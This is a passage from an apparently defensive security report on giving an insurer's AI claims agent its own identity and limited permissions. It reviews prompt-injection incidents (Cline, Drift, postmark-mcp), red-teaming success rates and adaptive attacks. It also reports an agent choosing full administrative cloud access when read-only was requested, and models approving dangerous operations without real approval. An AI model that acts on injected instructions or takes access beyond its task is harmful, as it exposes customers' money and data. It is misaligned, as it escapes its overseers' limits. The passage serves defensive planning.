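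The thefts involving Drift in August 2025 show how much an attacker can access with stolen tokens. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the US software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records, and Drift held tokens for those connections. Google's threat intelligence team reported that an attacker used stolen tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attacker searched the copied data for further credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from its support cases.

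The attacker stole the tokens from Drift without having to deceive its model. Salesloft traced the theft to an earlier break-in at its GitHub account, after which the attacker reached Drift's cloud systems and found the tokens there. A customer could have limited its loss by giving Drift access to fewer records and refusing requests from outside Drift's usual network addresses. Short-lived tokens would have helped only if the attacker could not also get the longer-lived credentials that renew them.

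An attacker who hijacks an agent can steal secrets that the agent can reach. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how this could happen at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. Cline used an AI agent to sort problem reports that anyone could post on its GitHub page. An attacker could hijack the agent with text in a report's title, make it run commands, and then use shared build files to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Eight days after Khan published his findings, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a different AI agent on users' computers. Cline had revoked credentials after the disclosure but had left a working one in place.

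Cline could have broken this chain by barring an agent that read strangers' text from running commands, or by keeping that agent's files separate from those used for releases. Fully revoking the credentials would also have prevented the bad release. The claims agent can't run commands, and its software presents the credentials without showing them to the model. The insurer should check this, because developers sometimes paste a key into an agent's instructions to get a trial working.

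### Permission decisions that go stale

Checking permissions takes time, so some systems check once and reuse the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that handles customer support tickets and gets broad access when it starts up. An attacker compromises an outside scheduling component connected to the agent. The agent still relies on its earlier permission checks, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a new check for every request. Weak separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

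For the insurer, stale decisions matter most during an attack. Suppose the payments system checks the claims agent's rights at 9:00 each morning and stores the result for 24 hours. At 9:15 the security team spots a hijacking and removes the agent's right to pay. The agent could keep paying until the next morning, while the team believed it had stopped the attack. If the agent paid every claim at the limit, the loss would approach A$400,000. Checking the agent's rights before each payment removes this delay, and at 200 claims a day the extra work for the payments system is negligible.

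### Tools and other agents

A tool can harm an agent through its output as well as its actions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, tools may return arbitrary instructions to the model, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one.

This happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a free add-on that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. The company behind Postmark had not made it. The security firm Koi found that, after a series of harmless versions, the add-on's publisher had added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Agents using the add-on had valid Postmark credentials and sent the emails they were supposed to send. A firm that had reviewed the add-on once and then accepted updates automatically would have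 missed the change. Staying on the approved version until each new one had been reviewed would probably have caught it.

An attack can spread further into a firm when one agent trusts another. Suppose the insurer's trial agent sorts each email by urgency and writes a one-line summary for the claims agent. If text in an email hijacks the trial agent, the attacker can control the summary's wording. A rule telling the claims agent to distrust claimants' emails wouldn't cover the summary, and verifying the sender wouldn't help because the summary really does come from the trial agent. The insurer should treat anything derived from an outsider's text as still coming from an outsider. Here, the insurer could limit the trial agent to returning "urgent" or "not urgent", which leaves no room for instructions.

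### Checking the model against OWASP's list

The Australian Signals Directorate advises firms to use up-to-date lists of agent risks for threat modelling, and names OWASP, a software security non-profit, as one source. OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

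The routes described so far cover most of these. Unexpected code execution matters less for the claims agent because it has no tool for running code, but the software that opens attachments could still have ordinary flaws. Some rogue agents act harmfully without any attacker, which is an insider risk.

An attacker can also exploit people's trust in an agent, a path that could easily be left off the three lists. Claims above A$2,000 go to a claims officer, who may rely on the agent's summary of the file. A hijacked agent could write a convincing summary of a false A$30,000 claim, and the officer could approve it under her own, higher limit. The agent's A$2,000 limit would not prevent that payment. For claims above the limit, the officer should open the original documents.

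### How often attacks succeed

CAISI's tests from January 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. CAISI attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich that includes a bank. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate test of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts.

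Models have become much harder to hijack since then, but the gap between known attacks and new ones has not closed. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the types of agent tested, those that worked through tools, as the claims agent does, were the most vulnerable, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the competition, although government institutes in the US and UK also took part.

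The competition overstates the danger in some ways. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger emailing the insurer would have to guess much of this. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

But the 0.5% counts every try, including early experiments, so it mostly measures how hard it is to find an attack that works. An attacker who finds one can reuse it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker might need hundreds of tries to get the first A$2,000 from the claims agent, but only two or three to get the next.

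Attacks also transfer between models. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes. An insurer that picks a cheaper, weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed for somebody else's agent.

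#### Repeated attempts

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is well below that, which suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. A firm is much safer if its own task is one of the hard ones, but it can't learn this from an average.

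More recent models resist ready-made attacks far better. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, which the testing company Gray Swan selected from its public competitions.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

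Among other developers' models, the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 on the tool-use tasks, which are the closest to claims handling.

The results were much worse when the attacker could adapt. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. With no added safeguards, 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut the rate to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test that favors the attacker much more than real life does, partly because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios.

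All the successful attacks in that test came from responses by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of the attacks on it worked. These filters look for cyber security and biology content, so a claim for a broken fence should seldom trigger them. Even so, the insurer's inventory should name any fallback model as well as the main one, because an attack only has to work on whichever model answers the request.

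#### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested seven agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks, first with an original attack and then with up to 64 attempts that an attacker could revise based on the agent's behaviour. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With revision, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

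GPT-5.5 had the best score of the seven models against the original attacks, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Sonnet 5. After the attacks were revised, they succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. A firm that chose between the two using only the original attacks would have picked the model that was weaker against the revised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that the tests miss.

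Revised attacks also succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something in an application. The success rates were 41% and 8% against Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5. Paying a claim changes something in an application, so the lower rates are more relevant to the A$2,000 payments. The higher rates are closer to the risk of a misleading summary for a claims officer.

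Newer Anthropic models are generally safer, and the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. The trend isn't reliable across the industry. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, but GPT-5 was more vulnerable (26.3%) than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). *INFUSE* also found that failed attacks can do damage. Attacks compromised only 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, but it completed just 53% of its normal work, down from 75%. At the insurer, that would mean delayed or mishandled claims, even if no money went to an attacker.

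None of these tests involved an agent that pays insurance claims, so the insurer can't treat their percentages as its own risk. But the results are good reason to assume that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed, and to limit what a hijacked agent can do. They also show that an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. An attacker could plausibly make 200 attempts, because the claims agent reads that many claims on an ordinary day and sending an email costs almost nothing. The insurer can make repeated attempts harder by accepting claims only against a valid policy and limiting how often someone can resubmit a claim. If it suspects an injection, it should send all further claims on that policy to a claims officer, so that the attacker can't keep revising the text until it works.

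## Giving the agent its own identity and credentials

The insurer can limit what a hijacked agent does only if its systems can tell the agent apart from other users. Whether they can depends on whose name the agent uses to log in.

### Whose name the agent uses

The agent can use a claims officer's login, share a service account with other programs, or have its own identity. If it has its own identity, it can also carry a record of the particular person it is working for, if there is one.

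| | Who the log names | How to cut the agent off | Access the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The officer, whoever acted | Change her password, which interrupts her work too | Everything she has |
| Shared service account | An account that several programs use | Disable the account, which stops all of them | Everything any of them needs |
| Own identity | The agent | Disable the agent | What its job needs, whoever it is working for |
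| Own identity with delegation | The agent and the officer | Disable the agent, or end her delegation | Only what the agent, the officer and the task all allow |

Borrowing an employee's login takes the least effort, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards body, describes it as already common. A variant is to run the agent on an employee's computer, under her account. A reasonable argument for this is that the agent can never open a file that she couldn't open herself. But the claims officer can approve claims above A$2,000, so an agent with her login could too. She would also have to give the agent the code from her phone, or someone would have to switch off that check for her account.

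A shared service account creates a different problem by giving every agent that uses it the same rights. If the claims agent and the trial agent both log in as "claims-automation", the trial agent, which only sorts email, also gets the rights the claims agent needs to pay people.

The claims agent needs only its own identity for most of its work. When it pays A$1,400 for a fence, for example, it is responding to an incoming email, and nobody has asked it to make the payment. If the insurer put the head of claims' name on every such payment so that the log always showed a person, the log would be misleading, because she approved the arrangement but never saw the payment. Her name belongs in the inventory, as the agent's owner.

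Delegation suits work that a person asked for, such as clearing the officer's queue while she is at lunch. It also prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. For example, an agent that answers staff questions using its own broad access could show a junior clerk a medical file she has no right to open. If the request also names the clerk, the policy system can check her rights as well as the agent's.

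The official advice all favors the last two rows of the table. The Australian Signals Directorate wants developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with "a cryptographically anchored identity", meaning one based on a key or certificate that no other agent has. NIST wants agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also treats agents as first-class identities. Nobody seems to defend shared logins on principle, but they persist because they get an agent working the same day.

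### Delegation step by step

Delegation usually uses OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to a system without giving it the user's password. A login server (the "authorisation server") issues tokens, and other systems accept them. RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, adds token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another better suited to the next step.

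At the insurer, the exchange would go like this:

1. The claims officer logs in with her password and a code from her phone. The login server gives her claims application a token that identifies her.
2. She tells the agent to clear her queue, and the application passes her token to the agent's software.
3. The agent's software sends the login server her token (the "subject token") and its own (the "actor token"). It also states that it wants to pay claims through the payments system.
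4. The login server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, that the officer may pay claims, and that this agent may act for her.
5. The login server signs a new token and returns it.
6. The agent's software presents the new token to the payments system, which checks the signature and the contents before it pays.

The new token might contain these fields, in simplified form.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
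|---|---|---|
| `sub` | claims-officer-417 | The person the agent is acting for |
| `act` | claims-agent | The agent making the request |
| `scope` | pay-claims | What the token permits |
| `aud` | payments-system | The intended recipient |
| `exp` | 12:15 pm | When the token expires, 15 minutes after issue |

The signature covers every field, so the agent can't change "pay-claims" to something broader without making the token invalid. The policy system should check the recipient field and refuse a token meant for the payments system. The officer's original token needs a narrow recipient too, because if the payments system accepted it directly, the agent could skip the exchange and act as her.

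RFC 8693 leaves most of the policy in step 4 to the firm. A subject token can include a `may_act` field that names who may act for its holder, or the login server can look this up in its own records.

The standard also allows a second kind of exchange, called impersonation. The new token then names only the officer, so the payments system can't detect that an agent is involved. This is better than a borrowed password, because the token expires and has a limited scope, but the payments log looks the same as if she had paid the claim herself. If a firm says it uses token exchange, an assessor should therefore ask to see a token and check that it has an `act` field and that the receiving system records that field, since many older systems log only the user's name.

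Even a complete delegated token shows only that the officer logged in and that the insurer's rules let the agent act for her, not that she wanted this payment. If an attachment hijacks the agent while she is at lunch, her name will be on a fraudulent payment, and the `act` field will be the main evidence that she didn't make it.

The "pay-claims" scope is also rather broad, since it isn't limited to a particular claim or amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more specific permissions. With it, a token could cover one payment of A$1,400 on one claim.

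### When one agent passes work to another

Delegation gets harder when the claims agent uses a second agent, such as one that needs the policy record to compare repairers' quotes with usual prices.

If the claims agent forwarded its own token, the second agent would have all the access that token grants, and the policy system would record the lookup under the claims agent's name. If the second agent used its own credential instead, the log would show the right program but not the officer, and any limits on her delegation would no longer apply. A price-checking agent that serves the whole company might well have access to every policy, even though the officer could see only household claims.

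RFC 8693 lets the `act` field contain another `act` field, so after a second token exchange the token can show that the price-checking agent is acting, that the claims agent came before it, and that the officer started the chain. Under the standard, the receiving system must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. If the insurer distrusts an agent in the middle of a chain, the login server has to refuse the exchange, because the policy system isn't supposed to refuse a token because of an earlier actor. The standard also doesn't require each new token to carry narrower permissions than the last.

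Several newer specifications deal with parts of this:

- Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, would carry the original user and the details of the transaction through a chain of internal systems. NIST describes the aim as helping to ensure that authority shrinks as it passes along.
- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is IETF work on how programs identify themselves to each other when a request crosses several systems.
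- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, also a draft, lets a company's login server vouch for a user to another company's application. The insurer could use it when an agent needs an outside service.

NIST was still calling the last two "emerging standards" in August 2026. The login company WorkOS considers delegation to a single agent workable, but warns firms that depend on deep delegation chains to "expect to pioneer". SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST, argues that OAuth and the other established standards don't fully cover such chains. Both companies sell identity products and could benefit from this gap, but the wording of RFC 8693 supports their view. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) also lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions.

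For now, the insurer should keep its delegation chains short. The Australian Signals Directorate advises firms to stop agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an explicit expiry and a recorded chain of grants. The claims agent should never pass a token directly to another agent. Every agent should request its own from the login server, so that the insurer has one place to refuse requests and one record of who made them.

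### Proving which program is asking

In step 3 of the exchange, the agent's software presents a token of its own. To get that token, it must first prove to the login server that it is the claims agent. If it does that with a password stored in a file, a thief who copies the file can request tokens at will.

Workload identity identifies a running program by where and how it runs, so the program doesn't need a stored password. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which the insurer could run using free software called SPIRE. An administrator first registers details of the claims agent, such as which computers it runs on and which packaged copy of the program is approved. A SPIRE helper program on each computer proves to a central server that the computer is genuine, often with a document signed by the cloud company. When the claims agent starts,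 it requests an identity from the helper. The helper uses the operating system to find out which program made the request, checks the result against the registered details, and, if they match, issues a certificate in the agent's name. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper replaces it automatically.

This identifies the software but doesn't check what the model has been reading. A hijacked claims agent is still the approved program on the approved computer, so it gets its certificate as usual. It also gets one if someone has edited its standing instructions, when the program loads them from elsewhere after it starts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents prove they are running unmodified code, and the insurer would have to extend that check to the instructions. The insurer should also run each agent as a separate program, because two agents inside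 one program would share an identity.

#### Mutual TLS and tokens tied to a key

The agent can use its certificate for mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. Normally only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both sides do. The agent's software proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate without sending that key, so someone who copies only the certificate cannot impersonate the agent.

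Ordinary tokens lack this protection because they are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The insurer can tie a token to the agent's certificate, so that the payments system accepts it only over a connection authenticated with that certificate. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) offers similar protection by making the software sign each request with its own key. NIST says DPoP can mitigate many token theft scenarios.

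The Australian Signals Directorate recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that nobody can later deny having made a request. Mutual TLS doesn't really provide this, because it authenticates the connection but leaves no signature on each request that an outsider could check later. Signing each payment request would provide it, and the Directorate separately recommends signed commands.

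#### Vaults and brokers

Some systems don't accept tokens. If the insurer's payments system is 15 years old, it may accept only a fixed API key. NIST notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A secret vault is a better place for the agent's keys. It encrypts them, releases each one only to programs that have proved their identity, and records every release. Some vaults can also create a temporary database password on request and delete it an hour later. But once the vault releases a key, the agent's software holds it, and an attacker who can make that software run commands may be able to read it.

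A credential broker goes further by keeping the key from both the model and the software around it. When the model requests a payment, the agent's software sends the request to the broker and proves its own identity. The broker checks that the agent may make this kind of request, attaches the payments key, sends the request on and returns only the result. For the claims agent, which can't run commands, this is a modest improvement on keeping the key out of the model's text, but for a coding agent it could prevent the sort of theft that happened at Cline.

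Most of the material on brokers for agents comes from people with a product or design to promote. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST, proposes separate compartments for an untrusted agent, a hardened broker, and a privileged program that carries out approved actions. SACR's *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms (AIAP)*, a market report that a security vendor distributes, describes a central broker as a "new SSO for Agents" (single sign-on, one login for many systems). Neither source is evidence of how well brokers work in practice, but the idea of keeping a secret away from the program most likely to leak it is sound.

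A broker also concentrates risk because it holds the keys for every agent. A break-in at the broker would be worse than a break-in at any one agent, and if the broker fails, all the agents stop. The insurer should give it at least the same very high rating as the claims agent. A hijacked agent can still request a payment through the broker.

### From issue to retirement

#### Issue

The insurer should create the claims agent's identity only after the head of claims has approved it. It should generate the agent's key on the computer that will use it, so that nobody has to email the key. APRA's practice guide recommends setting activation and deactivation dates for encryption keys in advance, and generating and storing keys in protected devices. If the insurer also set such dates for agent identities, each identity would stop working on a set date unless its owner renewed it.

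The insurer then adds the agent to a registry of permitted agents, which the login server checks before issuing any token. An agent missing from the registry can't log in, whereas an omission from the governance inventory has no effect until the next review. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants firms to bind each identity in the registry to authorised roles, so that the login server can refuse the trial agent a payments token. It makes sense to generate the registry from the inventory, because staff then have a strong incentive to keep the inventory up to date.

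Anyone who can edit the registry can create a working agent, so two people should approve each change, and no agent should be able to edit the registry. The Directorate says that agents must not modify their own privileges.

The registry covers only systems that rely on the login server. An old payments system that accepts a fixed key will accept it from any program, registered or not. A broker is useful again here, provided the payments system refuses connections from anywhere else.

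#### Rotation

Rotation means replacing a credential before it expires or leaks. Software rotates certificates and tokens automatically. For a fixed key, someone has to issue a new key, switch the agent to it, check that nothing still uses the old key, and then revoke the old key. People tend to skip the last two steps because the agent already works. The check may reveal a program that no one knew depended on the old key, so that it can be fixed before revocation causes an outage.

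#### Revocation

Revoking an agent's identity at the login server stops it getting new tokens but doesn't necessarily invalidate the token it already has. Many systems verify a token's signature themselves and never contact the login server, so a token that expires at 12:15 would keep working until then, even if the security team disabled the agent at 12:02. As with stale permission decisions, the remedy is a fresh check before each payment, in this case asking the login server whether the token is still valid. Payments then depend on the login server being up, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

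With delegation, the insurer can revoke one person's grant and leave the agent running for everyone else. The insurer should also end all of an officer's delegations automatically when she changes jobs or leaves.

#### Retirement

No personnel record marks the end of an agent, so the insurer needs another trigger, and an expiry date works well. If the head of claims has to renew the agent every six months, an agent that nobody remembers will stop automatically. When the insurer retires an agent deliberately, it should revoke the credentials first and then delete the accounts, including those at outside services. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests that SCIM, an existing standard for managing accounts across systems, could be used to create, update and revoke agents' identities. The insurer should never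 give a retired agent's name to a new one, because it would then be unclear which agent the old logs refer to.

### A stolen key, a short token and a hijacked agent

If a thief copies a fixed API key and the insurer doesn't find out for 30 days, the thief can use it that whole time. A 15-minute token expires whether or not anybody notices the theft, so the thief has at most 15 minutes to use it, and about half that on average if the theft happens at a random moment in the token's life.

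In fifteen minutes, a thief's program making one payment a second could still make 900 payments of A$2,000, or A$1.8 million, unless the payments system limits the total. The comparison also assumes that the thief got only the token. As with Drift, a thief who also gets the credential that renews the tokens can keep getting new ones.

Short-lived tokens don't stop a hijacked agent. At 12:14 the agent's software makes its usual request for another token. It has the right key, is running on the right computer and is in the registry, so the login server issues one. Over 30 days the server would issue 2,880 tokens for the payments system, all of them genuine. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and issuing credentials just in time for high-impact actions. Requiring fresh proof would stop a thief who has only a copied token,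 but a hijacked agent could still provide it because it has the key. Just-in-time credentials help against hijacking only if something other than the agent decides when they are needed.

So the insurer should make renewal depend on facts that the agent doesn't control. The login server could issue a payment token only for a claim that is open in the claims system and unpaid, and put that claim's number in the token. An attacker with a fraudulent claim might still get a hijacked agent to pay it, but would need another open, unpaid claim for each further payment. Delegated tokens can depend on the officer's login session. If her session ends at 1 pm, the agent loses its right to act for her until she logs in again, whatever text it has read.

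Asking a person to approve each renewal would be a poor substitute. An agent that runs continuously and renews four credentials every 15 minutes would generate 384 approval requests a day. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this with attacks that flood someone with login prompts until they accept one.

### What the rules ask for

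APRA says in its practice guide to CPS 234 that access to information assets should be attributable to "an individual, hardware or software", so a payment that no person requested can be attributed to the claims agent alone. APRA also expects firms to prohibit shared accounts and passwords, with a possible exception for generic accounts where technology makes sharing unavoidable. A firm with an old payments system might rely on that exception, but its case is weak if a broker could identify each agent before the shared key is used. APRA prefers firms to generate passwords for high-risk activities rather than store them. Its examples are card and internet banking transactions, but the same reasoning favours short-lived tokens for agents.

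The European Union's technical standards under DORA require firms to uniquely identify and authenticate the people and systems that access their information. The duty to give each person a unique identity matched to a unique account covers only staff and suppliers' staff. An agent is clearly a system, so the insurer would still have to identify it, but the standards leave open whether it needs its own account. They do require firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to manage every account from creation to termination. Firms must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

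New York's Part 500 has no comparable rule about unique identities. It requires firms to review access privileges at least annually, disable accounts that are no longer necessary, and end access promptly after departures. A forgotten agent could therefore keep its account for up to a year before the rule clearly required anyone to review it. Part 500 indirectly discourages firms from letting agents use employees' logins, because it requires multi-factor authentication for individuals. A firm that turned this off so an agent could use an officer's account would also turn it off for the officer.

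The Australian Signals Directorate asks for much more than any of these regulators. Its advice isn't binding, but an Australian insurer can't safely ignore it, because APRA expects controls to reflect current sound practice in the industry, including in areas that APRA's own guide doesn't cover. If the claims agent logged in with an officer's password and something went wrong, the insurer would have to explain why it hadn't followed its own government's published advice.

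On 15 September 2026, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, and are aimed at US federal agencies and cloud providers, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). The guidelines don't bind an insurer, but its cloud provider may well follow them.

### NIST's unfinished project

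The most ambitious attempt to turn all this into practical instructions is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes how it built them. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues outlined a possible project on agents' identities in a draft concept paper, which was open for comment until 2 April.

Much of the paper consists of questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to issue and revoke keys, and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. The project would start with agents that a company runs for itself, so it would cover the claims agent but not an agent that a customer sends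 to the insurer.

SpruceID answered the question about fixed or temporary identities by proposing that the agent keep one long-lived identity, for accountability, and receive short-lived permissions for each task. That fits the claims agent well. SpruceID also wants agents to carry digitally signed permissions that any system can check without contacting the issuer, and suggests that NIST test this against ordinary OAuth delegation. Such permissions are attractive for agents that work across many companies. They are less useful inside one insurer, because the payments system can easily reach the login server, and contacting it makes quick revocation possible.

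The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In mid-November, the project's web page still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments" (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The page uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis, but it has yet to publish a draft project description. In October, NIST continued its series of posts on the subject with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

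The practice guide therefore seems unlikely to be finished soon, and the insurer has no good reason to wait for it. OAuth token exchange, mutual TLS and SPIFFE are available now and are enough for one agent acting under its own name or on behalf of one officer. The drafts mostly matter for longer chains, which the claims agent doesn't need. If the insurer does adopt a draft, it should keep that code in the login server or the broker, so that it can replace the code when the final standard changes without rebuilding every agent.

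## Deciding what the agent may do

Once the claims agent has its own identity, the insurer can assign it permissions. The insurer should first decide whether an agent should do this work.

### Whether to use an agent at all

The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out the claims agent, whose sensitivity the insurer has rated as very high. But APRA found firms already trialling AI in claims triage and loan processing, and warned that "failing to embrace AI may put businesses at a strategic disadvantage".

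The case for caution is that a persistent attacker will probably hijack the agent eventually, and that some of the harm would be permanent. The insurer couldn't undo the leak of a medical report, though it may recover a payment. Until security practices and standards mature, the Directorate wants firms to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It also advises them to consider alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. The insurer could instead write an ordinary program that pays claims under A$500 from a fixed price list, and an email couldn't give that program new instructions.

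The case for going ahead is that claimants would get their money sooner, especially after a storm, when officers have the longest queues. Officers fall for forged quotes too. Most insurance files contain personal information, so a strict reading of the advice would bar agents from nearly all of an insurer's work. A ban might also lead staff to build their own agents, which are harder to find and control.

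Some claims-handling actions suit an agent much better than others. The Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the claims agent, the classification might look like this.

| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | Harm if an attacker controls it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a note | Yes, if the agent can only add notes | A misleading record | Allow |
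| Look up the policy behind an open claim | No, once the details leave the firm | One customer's details leak | Allow |
| Email the claimant at the address on file | No | False or private information goes out | Allow, with fixed templates |
| Pay up to A$2,000 to the account on file | Sometimes | A customer gets money she isn't owed | Allow after a trial |
| Pay an account that isn't on file | Rarely | Money goes to a stranger | Claims officer decides |
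| Change a customer's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Later payments go to a stranger | Never |

The insurer could start by having the agent propose payments and officers make them. If the proposals are sound for three months, it could let the agent pay up to A$500, and later A$2,000. The Directorate recommends this kind of phased deployment. Letting the agent pay claims this way is defensible, but it departs from the official advice, and the insurer's board should know that and record its reasons.

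### Least privilege when nobody can predict the next step

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle is meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it works even when nobody knows how a program will go wrong.

An engineer can work out what access the renewal program needs from its code, but can't do the same for an agent. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how a firm can establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable". An agent may need to read five earlier claims to handle one claim, and none to handle the next. If the insurer grants all the access that any claim could require, the agent will have far more than it needs for the claim it is handling.

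The insurer can set limits on the claims agent even though nobody can predict which tool the model will request next. Claims officers have done this job for years and can list everything it involves, and that list limits what the agent may do. The insurer can then narrow the agent's access for each claim. While the agent handles the broken fence, it can open that customer's policy and earlier claims but no other customer's. If the insurer has 500,000 policies, a hijacking during that claim exposes one of them.

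When the ceiling is sometimes too low, the system should refuse the request and pass the claim to an officer. The head of claims can review the refusals each month and decide whether to allow more. The agent shouldn't make that decision, because models can request too much access even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

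Something other than the model also has to enforce the limits. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them rule on 150 cases, five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and one model permitted all of them because it took "please execute this" as approval. Jing worked alone and wrote the cases, so the exact percentage may not carry over to other work. The inconsistency matters more, because repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, and an insurer couldn't accept a payment limit applied that inconsistently.

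### Roles, attributes and fresh decisions

Under role-based access control, the insurer would create a role such as "claims payer", attach permissions to it and assign it to the agent. A reviewer can read the permissions in a minute. But the role allows a payment of A$1,400 whether the claim is open or closed, and whether the money goes to the customer or a stranger.

Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request using facts about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances. A rule could let the agent pay only if the claim is open and unpaid, the amount is within the policy's cover, and the account matches the customer's record. Booth and colleagues list Next Generation Access Control, a standard of this type, as a candidate for NIST's project, partly because it can update permissions when events occur. These rules work only if the facts are reliable. If anyone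 with a customer's password can change her bank details through an online form, checking the account on file gives little protection, so the insurer should send claims with recently changed details to an officer.

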